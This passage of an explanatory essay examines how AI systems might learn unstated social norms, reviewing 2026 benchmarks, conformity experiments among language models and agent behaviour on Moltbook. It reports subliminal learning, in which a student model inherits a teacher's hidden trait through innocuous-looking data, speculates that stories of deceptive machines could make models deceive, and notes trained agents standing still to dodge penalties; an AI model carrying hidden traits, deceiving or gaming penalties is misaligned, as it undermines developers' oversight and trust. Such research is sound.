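People also have to infer how far a rule extends. One statistical account Nichols includes is the size principle, under which examples that all fall within a narrow category favour a narrow rule over a broader one that also covers them. Suppose the taped patch covers 4 floor tiles, the area around the counter covers 12, including the patch, and the newcomer sees three reprimands, all for standing on the patch. If the whole area were off limits and violations were spread evenly over it, the probability of all three being on the patch would be (4/12)³, or 1 in 27. The reprimands therefore favour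 the narrower rule by 27 to 1. A rule can also depend on who is involved. Nichols gives the example of the Mbuti, who consider it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders.

### What a pure predictor could learn from sanctions

If the recordings include people's reactions, a predictor has to forecast those too. Suppose it trains on many cafés, and keeping to the wall is a norm in half of them and a habit in the rest. Knowing which applies in a given café would reduce the predictor's loss per customer by about 0.005 for routes and a further 0.027 for reactions. Including reactions therefore makes the total reduction about six times as large, although it is still small.

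Such a predictor could learn to estimate whether a given action will bring a sanction, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier does. But it would have to identify sanctions for itself, whereas their agents all had the information that a zap could signal disapproval. As the researchers point out, a car horn can be a rebuke or a warning, and drivers usually tell which from the context. A useful test would be whether a predictor that has seen a customer cough at a queue-jumper also predicts that other customers will frown or complain. If it does, it may have learned that coughing, frowning and complaining are different ways of objecting to the same thing.

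However, the data may not contain the reactions. Traffic recordings with vehicles' positions but no sound miss any honking. Sanctions can also come much later, as when a diner leaves a one-star review several days after a meal. A model with a memory as short as DyaPlex's could not connect the review to the meal.

A system can forecast sanctions accurately without having any reason to avoid them. Vinitsky and colleagues had to add rewards to make their agents enforce the group's standards, and the agents complied because they lost points when they were zapped. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a built-in penalty for breaking any norm it believed in. A predictor trained only on recordings has no such rewards or penalties. If it generates a customer who cuts across the room, it can also generate the waiter's reprimand, and both may be accurate predictions.

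## How well do current systems pick up norms they have not been told?

Applying a familiar norm without a reminder and learning an unfamiliar one are different abilities, and researchers tested both in 2026. Most language models can explain why customers shouldn't push into a queue, but a model sent to fetch a coffee may still plan a route past the queue if the request doesn't mention queues. Knowing about ordinary queues is little help in a café where customers line up in a zigzag.

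### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 550 simulated scenes covering 11 everyday tasks. A model receives a first-person image, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a plan. The model can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention. For example, to get to the other side of a road, it can use the crossing or walk straight over.

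Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, could often follow norms but rarely did so without being prompted. Overall, their plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised the share that did both to 34.5%, and stating the rule raised it to 50.6%. Where the norm was to keep out of private rooms, stating it raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%.

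Even when given the rule, the models failed in about half of all trials. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but cases where a model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help.

| Added to the prompt | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
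| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A small model's guess at the relevant norm, with evidence from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A person's description of the relevant objects | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant objects improved compliance almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems have more trouble picking out the relevant evidence in a scene than knowing about norms in general. This is plausible, but whoever wrote the descriptions had already decided which objects mattered, and mentioning a dirty cup comes close to suggesting that somebody should wash it.

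Some failures may also occur because models take instructions literally. Without a hint, none of the plans followed the norms about washing used dishes and returning shared objects, though more than 60% reached the goal. A model that stops once it has completed the request may still have learned that people usually wash up. The researchers chose the norms themselves and acknowledge that these are not universal. A model also submits its whole plan in advance, so it cannot correct itself when somebody disapproves.

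### Expecting too much punishment

To learn norms from other people's disapproval, a newcomer needs some idea of when people disapprove. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "metanorms" for shared expectations about how people respond to norm violations. The paper presents NormReact, a set of 450 written scenarios in which somebody breaks a norm. People labelled the emotions and reactions they would expect, taking into account the violator's gender and how close the observers were to the violator.

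People and six AI models answered 16 questions, according to a newspaper report on the research, Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t*. The questions covered what the violator would feel, what friends and relatives, acquaintances and strangers would feel and do, and which reaction would be appropriate. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and three smaller models that anyone can download.

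All six models expected more disapproval, confrontation, gossip and avoidance than people did, especially where people expected observers to do nothing. Agreement between models and people also fell as the observers became more distant from the violator, which is a problem for a newcomer surrounded by strangers.

An observer who overestimates how often people punish norm violations would dismiss real norms too readily when no one objects. In the earlier café example, a customer who cut across the room had a 0.8 probability of being reprimanded if keeping to the wall was a norm and 0.02 if it was a habit, so silence by itself favoured a habit by about 5 to 1 (0.98 to 0.2). If the true probability under a norm is only 0.3, silence favours a habit by 1.4 to 1.

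The models may expect too much because people seldom write about times when somebody broke a rule and nobody said anything. However, Rai and colleagues compared the models with people's expectations, which could also be wrong, rather than with what observers do in real situations.

### Learning an arbitrary norm

Li and colleagues tested models on their 50 invented norms in NormGym, which simulates ten public places on grids. A language model controls a newcomer, who spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine scripted agents. The newcomer has its own goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. An agent that breaks the norm loses 20 points and carries a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. At least one of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also learn from others' violations.

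At each step the model writes down its best guess at the norm. It then enters new episodes with its last guess, which it can no longer revise. In these episodes the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Type of norm, with an example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human attempts |
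|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure: nobody may move on turns divisible by three | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination: customers queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation: each group has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0% of episodes, and none of four smaller models exceeded 4%. Opus 5's success rate fell only slightly, to 51.3%, in places the newcomer had not visited before, so what it learned was not tied to one floor plan. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success rate, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm.

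The 88% human figure is based on only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts on average. The researchers collected this data to show that the tasks are solvable. It doesn't measure how well a typical person does, so it cannot establish that Opus 5 is worse than most people.

### Whose mistakes do the models learn from?

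Li and colleagues also tracked how the stated guesses changed. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol scored each guess from 1 to 7 against the real norm, and people who checked its scores agreed with about 70% of them. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after the newcomer watched others comply. People who did the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

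In one NormGym episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of somebody from another group. Every violation in NormGym brings a cross, so a single unpunished move of this kind would be enough to refute the guess. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and nobody received a cross, but the model kept its guess until the newcomer broke the real norm and lost points.

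The design may explain part of this pattern. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt includes a text report of it, and the model's memory keeps up to five such violations after they drop out of its record of the last ten steps. When another agent breaks the norm, the cross appears only in the image. The memory has no entry for it, so the model can retain it only by mentioning it in its reasoning or its guess. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of violation the same way. This difference in recording explains less of the failure to learn from compliance, because the memory did list the other agents' recent positions.

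Some evidence suggests that models can learn from others' compliance when it comes as text. In *SCENE* (2026), a test of norms in group chats, two frontier models committed fewer later breaches if they had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach. Smaller models did not show this pattern. The finding is a correlation, and most chat norms are familiar. Models also kept some old habits. Their compliance averaged 99% in groups that used informal address but 64% in groups that used formal address.

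### Have they learned a norm or copied a habit?

A newcomer could succeed in NormGym by copying whatever the others do. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues chose eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. In some episodes the agents all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms, but did worse with the two that forbade leaving by a particular door. In one of those, it interpreted the pauses as queueing or giving way and missed the rule about the door.

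This is some evidence against mere copying, but success rates are inconclusive because a newcomer that copied the pauses would break no rule and would probably still reach its goals in time. The model's stated guesses are more informative, and it reportedly never named the extra habit as the norm. The test covered only one model and only norms it had already mastered.

Li and colleagues also split Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules and found that 43% had no basis in the real norm. For example, in a café where the queue bends to the left, the model described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and areas to avoid. The simulated orchard learner also tended to accept too many norms. NormGym hardly penalises this, since an unnecessary detour loses a tenth of a point per step. In a real café, a robot that obeyed several imaginary rules could get in people's way.

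### Does practice help?

Li and colleagues trained small networks from scratch by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café where they had trained. With the penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and throughout about a fifth of episodes, apparently because they had learned that standing still avoids most penalties. The better of the two designs succeeded in 12.7% of episodes.

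The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four kinds of exercise. The test had three episodes per norm, and the model failed all 51 before fine-tuning.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Success in NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted action that serves the goal | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
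| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing actions and judging moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

Judging other agents' moves amounts to predicting sanctions, because every violation brings one. The model that practised this became much better at it, but it did not succeed in a single episode and reached no more of its goals than the untrained model. Comparing it with the models that practised choosing actions or picking norms is not quite fair, because only those models had first trained on successful episodes.

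Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids that problem, because both models started from the same point. Adding practice at forecasting sanctions raised success from one of 51 episodes to seven. The difference is promising but small, and it comes from a single training run. Even the best of these models rarely revised its guess after watching others, so practice on the exercises did not fix the main weakness.

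### Finding the rules of a crossing

The other agents in NormGym follow scripts. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how people coordinate, using recordings of 96 people at Tsinghua University playing 3,456 two-person games. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. They can change speed but not steer. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed, and the first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian's score is −150 and the vehicle's is −100.

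The pair's combined score is therefore −250 after a collision. Otherwise it is 150 minus the cost of changing speed, whoever goes first. The researchers sorted the games by combined score and looked for differences between good and bad ones. They identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games it soon becomes clear who will go first. A network trained on the games forecasts whether the pedestrian will go first, the vehicle will go first or they will collide. The researchers measure its uncertainty as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1.58 when all three are equally likely.
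- **Value alignment.** One player presses ahead and the other yields. Each player has an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. From equal starts, it is more often the vehicle, which has less to lose in a collision.

The name "value alignment" suggests something about the players' attitudes, but the angles come entirely from their movements. With speeds scaled to make the pedestrian and the vehicle comparable, the formula for player 1 is

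$$\tan\theta_1 = \frac{e^{\bar v_2}}{e^{\bar v_1}\,e^{d_1}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tan\theta_1\tan\theta_2 = e^{-(d_1+d_2)}$$

Here $\bar v$ is a player's average speed so far, and $d$ is the player's current speed minus the average for all games. The average speeds cancel in the product. The angles add up to exactly 90° when $d_1 + d_2 = 0$, so one player is going faster than usual and the other slower by the same amount. This is a sensible way for two people to avoid a collision, regardless of what they think of each other.

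### What the principles did for language models

Yang and colleagues first tested five small, fast language models in an open loop, using recordings of the human games. At 6,924 moments, a model took over one player for two seconds while the other continued as recorded. With only a description of the game, three of the models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people and were no more likely to go first. A fourth went first more often but at greater risk, and the fifth was too cautious. Adding the three principles to the prompt reduced the first three models' risk below the human level without making them less likely to go first.

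In a closed loop, the partner reacts to what the system does. The language models were too slow for this, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the choices that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had made under different prompts. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games against these networks, believing they were playing against people. When a person played with the network based on the three principles, the pair's combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic network, and 43% higher than that of pairs of people in the original games. The human partners averaged 68 points with this network, more than with any of the others.

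It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the principles themselves. The prompt that explained them also included extra measurements at every moment, such as the forecasting network's uncertainty, and direct advice about when to accelerate or slow down. The same forecasting network supplied the collision risks used to score the open-loop test. The combined score with the three principles was also only 12% higher than with a much simpler prompt, which just told the model to give more weight to avoiding collisions than to crossing. This implies that the model with the simpler prompt beat pairs of people by about 28%.

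The researchers also trained agents by trial and error, with and without rewards based on the principles. The average risk of collision was about 0.15 without these rewards and 0.05 with them. However, the agents that received them also had a reward for the pair's combined welfare and twice the penalty for collision risk, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the principles either.

### Did imitation miss the norms?

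Yang and colleagues conclude that the logic of human coordination "cannot be recovered from trajectory imitation". They base this on four small networks trained to copy people's decisions, using either all the games or progressively better selections of them. In simulated games between networks, none of the four did as well as the network based on the three principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than the other three, probably because its examples never showed anyone recovering from a bad start.

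But the winning network was also an imitator. It had the same architecture and was trained to copy DeepSeek's decisions, so the comparison shows that the choice of whom to copy matters. People scored lower than the winning network, so a perfect copy of people would too. Testing whether imitation misses what people do would require comparing the imitators with people, but the new participants never played against them. The networks also used only the last second of movement, so they poorly represent the larger predictors described earlier.

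The researchers found the principles in the data, so the data evidently contained them. The researchers also had the scores, and they compared good games with bad ones. Training a system to copy every game equally does not reward it for making that comparison.

It is unclear whether the principles are social norms. Players could not object to each other's behaviour and didn't know whom they were playing. They lost points for collisions under the rules of the game, whether or not anybody thought colliding was wrong. The analysis used movements and scores, which cannot show whether players thought the one behind ought to yield.

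Advantage awareness looks most like a convention, because it gives two players a way to decide who goes first. When the researchers made networks play against copies of themselves, those without it scored worse because both copies tended to make the same choice. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) allows for conventions that people follow because of precedent, without sanctions, and does not count these as norms. Players may have brought real norms about giving way into the laboratory, but good strategy would produce much the same behaviour.

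### Finding a norm and following it

In both NormAct and NormGym, models could follow many norms that they did not apply or discover on their own. A robot that overlooks a familiar norm may only need a reminder, which its makers can write in advance. They can't do this for local rules that outsiders don't know about, so the robot has to discover those itself. The best result so far at discovering such rules is Opus 5's 55.3%, in a world where every violation brings an immediate and unmistakable penalty.

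In a real café, customers may object late, indirectly or not at all, and NormReact suggests that models misjudge how often people will object. None of the four main studies had a model learn an unfamiliar norm from the reactions of real people.

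## What changes when the behaviour being learned from is a machine's?

Suppose delivery robots start queuing for takeaway orders alongside the café's human customers. They run the same software, so they all go round the yellow tape in the same way. A newcomer who counts detours now includes the robots' detours, although a single line of code may explain all of these.

Recorded interactions already include machine behaviour in several forms. Chat logs include an AI assistant's replies as well as a person's messages. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, exchange messages with each other. Developers generate synthetic dialogues to train other models, as Thinking Machines Lab did to teach refusals. People also write a lot about how AI systems behave, and language models learn from that text. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in early 2026,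 grew to over two million registered agents within weeks, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026).

This matters to a predictor because machines can develop their own conventions, pass on their tendencies to models trained on their output, and change how people behave.

### Conventions among language models

In the naming game described earlier, people earned money by choosing the same name for a face. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

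Groups running three of the four models settled on a shared letter by about round 15, while groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In a version with two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. The agents had no clear preference in their first two rounds, but by the third they chose M 56% of the time. Small preferences like this pushed whole groups towards one letter, and testing agents with no history would not reveal these preferences.

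The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

The model was prompted to predict a player's next choice, and its prediction became that player's move. A predictor that acts on its own predictions can therefore help create the pattern it predicts. But the agents lost points under the game's rules, not because anyone disapproved, so the shared letter was a convention without sanctions.

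### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of the others' opinions on two equivalent options and asked it to choose. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

where $m$ is the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If 30 out of 50 agents favour the first option, $m$ is 0.2. When $\beta$ is 1, an agent chooses that option 60% of the time, which only reproduces the existing split. When $\beta$ is 3, it does so 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

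In 20 simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, $\beta$ was lower in larger groups. The researchers estimated that groups could agree up to a size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and compared these limits with the size of informal human groups.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the limit, that models get worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list gets longer. If so, the limit has little to do with social life. But De Marzo et al. had found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as the lists grew, so the explanation remains open.

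Models often already favour one option. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) added this bias to the formula and tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. One pair was about whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always moved towards gender identity, but when 45 of the 50 started in favour of biological sex, nearly every group stayed with that view. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups of the same model always ended up favouring renewables.

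A group could also keep an opinion after its cause had gone. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion on gender. Somebody who inferred the remaining agents' preferences from their choices would get them backwards. The researchers call such a state "misaligned", meaning only that a group holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even split.

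### Is it conformity or repetition?

A prompt that lists other agents' answers also repeats an answer several times. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the effect of attributing answers to other agents from the effect of repetition. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with some added text. When the added text asserted an answer, it stated the same wrong answer six times.

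| Text shown before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

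Most of the effect remained when the answer was not attributed to anyone, and attributing it to numbered people slightly reduced the effect. Attributing it to an expert panel increased the effect, but a model could treat the experts' answer as better evidence even if their approval had no influence on it. Larger models also conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested did so, mainly towards answers close to their own, and that ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

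People follow norms to avoid disapproval, as well as because they treat others as a source of information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for conformity to avoid disapproval in language models by using a question with no correct answer. A model joins a meeting of 20 that is voting on whether to display an apple or a banana. In the prompt, the researchers give the model a private preference for one fruit and tell it that several colleagues prefer the other.

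Four of six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Five did so more often when the prompt said that the vote would affect later evaluations of them. Repetition can't explain these differences, because the colleagues gave the same answers in each comparison. The models evidently respond to descriptions of social consequences. But the votes had no actual consequences, and a model that only predicted how a person would vote in such a meeting would behave the same way.

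### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook let researchers study agents outside such experiments. Its members can post, comment and vote in topical communities. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent typically downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carries it out, for example by reading new posts and perhaps commenting on one.

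In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed about a million posts and concluded that agents form and enforce norms. They grouped similar posts within 189 communities and asked a language model whether each group showed a clear norm. At least one group did in 130 of the communities. But recurring kinds of post are only a regularity, which could equally be a habit.

Feng and colleagues have better evidence of enforcement. Agents flooded the site with short blocks of code to trade a digital token, and on 9 February these made up 96% of all posts. The researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities that had nothing to do with tokens, and 305 of them complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached. The complaints look like sanctions, but they do not show whether the agents responsible took any notice.

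Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. They identified instructions by keywords in posts, such as "run" or "must", and warnings by keywords in replies, such as "unsafe" or "risky". They could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

Agents rarely used downvotes, the site's built-in way to show disapproval. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. On posts, downvotes came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit, a similar site for people, they typically make up 10–20% of votes. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Agents largely ignored the site's encouragement to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist. Whether agents sanction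 one another on Moltbook may therefore depend on what somebody has told them to do.

Feng and colleagues also argue that agents respond to social rewards, because the agents published more posts after their most popular one than before it. However, the same pattern would appear if early posts attracted more votes, even if agents didn't respond to those votes.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was the machines' own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and how some people got round the site's checks to post spam. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which draws on interviews with owners, found that they had more influence on the material and direction than on individual posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the content that attracted the most attention, including claims of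 consciousness and new religions, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of human prompting.

### Tendencies that pass between models

A model trained on another model's output may also acquire traits its developers did not want. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. Students sometimes took on the obsession, even though the numbers never mentioned cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, a student might answer something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a smaller open model.

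A developer who searched the training data for mentions of cats would find none. If undesirable tendencies can spread this way, filtering bad behaviour out of a recording is not enough to make it safe to learn from.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original numbers unchanged and adjusting a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a predictor trained in another way might not be affected. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All the student's data in these experiments also came from one teacher with one trait, whereas a recording of a busy website mixes the output of many models, which could dilute any single tendency.

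Text about AI could influence a model more directly. A language model learns to predict what AI systems do in stories, news reports and research papers. When developers give it the role of an AI assistant, those predictions may shape its behaviour, much as predictions became moves in the naming game. Stories about deceptive machines could make the model more likely to deceive, and accounts of reliable ones could make it less likely to. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different accounts of AI. They would need to compare the models both before and after the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant, since that training could weaken the effect.

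### People and machines influence each other

People also learn from machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents had to agree on a description. People and agents each moved towards the other's wording. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, though this reluctance weakened in groups with many agents. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites earlier studies in which several AI characters who shared participants' identity could increase people's willingness to donate or shift their biases on social issues.

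A recording of people made today may already reflect the influence of models from a year ago. If developers train new models on it, those models can pass that influence back to the people who talk to them.

Repeated training on generated data can also reduce variety. Suppose that 2 out of 100 recorded customers jump the queue. A model learns this rate exactly and generates 100 new customers, and each later model learns only from the customers generated by the one before it. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 generated customers jumps the queue, in which case no later model will learn that anybody does. If this continues long enough, queue-jumping disappears 98% of the time and becomes universal the other 2%. On average, the probability that two randomly chosen customers behave differently shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ in each round, where $n$ is the number of customers generated.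 With 100 customers, it halves in about 69 rounds. With a million, the loss over the same period is negligible.

Developers often make a model favour likely outputs to avoid strange ones, and variety then disappears much faster. Suppose 70% of customers leave by the front door and 30% by the side door, and each model squares the probabilities it has learned and rescales them before generating data. The share leaving by the front door rises to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. Keeping the human recordings limits this loss of variety. If they make up half of the training data in every round, the share leaving by the side door settles at about 17%.

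This is a particular problem for learning norms, because the most informative events are rare. Café scenes generated in this way soon contain no queue-jumpers, and so nobody coughing to show disapproval. A model trained on these scenes could learn that people queue, but would have no evidence that they are expected to.

### Knowing who is a machine

Labelling which participants are machines can improve forecasts considerably. Suppose the staff remove the yellow tape. Nine out of ten people now walk straight across, but the robots still go round because nobody has updated the robots' map. If half the customers are robots, a predictor without labels can do no better than forecast a 0.55 probability of a detour for everyone, with an average loss of 0.69. Labels reduce the average loss to 0.16.

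Without them, a predictor could mistake the robots' outdated map for a norm or count the same evidence many times. On the earlier figures, one reprimand for cutting across the room favours a norm over a habit by 20 to 1, and three involving unconnected people favour it by 8,000 to 1. If the three reprimands come from robots running the same software, they may favour a norm by little more than 20 to 1, since one programmer's decision could explain them all. Language models seem prone to a similar error. Hu and Qu found that repeating one wrong answer could be more persuasive than attributing it to several speakers.

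Most agents on Moltbook never vote, so a predictor that counted silence as approval, as the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study did, would wrongly predict that Moltbook's agents approve of nearly everything.

The labels themselves may be wrong. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) presents its data as free of any mixing between people and agents, but the evidence of human prompting casts doubt on this. Researchers have interpreted the timing of posts in conflicting ways. *The Moltbook Illusion* treats regular posting as a sign that an agent is acting by itself, since the checklist runs on a schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly, often in bursts with less than a second between actions, and took this as a sign of automation. Both could be right if people start scripts that then post faster than anyone could type. Such posts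 don't fit neatly under either label, so it would be useful to record who started an action as well as what carried it out.

The beliefs of the people in a recording also matter. Someone who thinks she is dealing with a machine may not bother to object when it pushes in front of her, so whoever makes the recording should note whether people knew that their partner was a machine.

### The case for learning from machines

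Machine data has the advantage of being quick to produce in large amounts. Moltbook's agents, for example, wrote over 1.3 million posts in 40 days. Machine data can also come with information that recordings of people lack. In PHASE, every shape's goal is known because it was assigned, and in NormGym, the norm in force is known.

With machines, researchers can sometimes inspect the cause of the behaviour as well, by looking up the instructions behind it, which nobody can do for a human habit. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to identify six changes and compare what agents did before and after. This is similar to the poker example, in which reading the player's code could show why she called.

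A stated goal is not always the real one, however. Many Moltbook agents have a profile that describes their interests. Feng and colleagues measured how similar agents' posts were to their own profiles, using random pairs of profiles and posts as a baseline. Only 5.8% of posts matched their agent's profile more closely than 95% of the random pairs did, and chance alone would give 5%. The profiles were therefore almost useless for predicting what agents would write. A predictor trained to treat them as goals would learn that goals hardly affect behaviour.

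Developers can also generate situations that cameras seldom record. They could produce a thousand scenes of somebody jumping the queue to replace the rare violations that repeated training tends to remove. But the model that generates the scenes must also generate the bystanders' reactions, and the models tested with NormReact predicted more confrontation and gossip than people did. Unless developers correct the reactions against recordings of real people, a model trained on such scenes would learn to predict a reprimand where most customers would say nothing.

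## How does a discriminator test whether behaviour looks human?

Developers who generate café scenes need to check whether the customers behave like real ones. They could compare statistics such as walking speed, but somebody has to think of each one. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) cites an experiment in which people could tell real groups of fish from simulated ones, even though the two matched on the measures the researchers had chosen. A discriminator can pick up such differences without anyone having to list them first.

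Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated scenes, and label them.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to output the probability that a scene is real.
4. Count how many of the test scenes it labels correctly.
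5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high.

With 400 test scenes, tossing a coin would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a score of 60% is good evidence of a difference.

### The best possible discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real life and $q(x)$ its probability under the model. If half the scenes in the test are real, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ is one of them:

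$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that this is the ideal discriminator, in that no other has a lower cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{p(x),q(x)\} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the model matches real life exactly and 1 if the two have no scenes in common. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result in terms of the error rate, which is (1 − TV)/2 for the best classifier.

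Suppose a discriminator must decide whether a reply came from a person or a model by how long it took.

| Delay | People | Model | $D(x)$ | Best guess | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | Person | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Either | 0.15 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | Model | 0.25 |

The best possible accuracy is 65%, which matches the formula for a total variation distance of 0.3. If the discriminator receives only one delay, more data or computing power cannot raise this accuracy.

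A longer recording makes the task easier. If the delays are independent, a discriminator can reach 88% accuracy by comparing the numbers of short and long delays over ten replies. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of each interaction the discriminator received.

### Why it needs both partners

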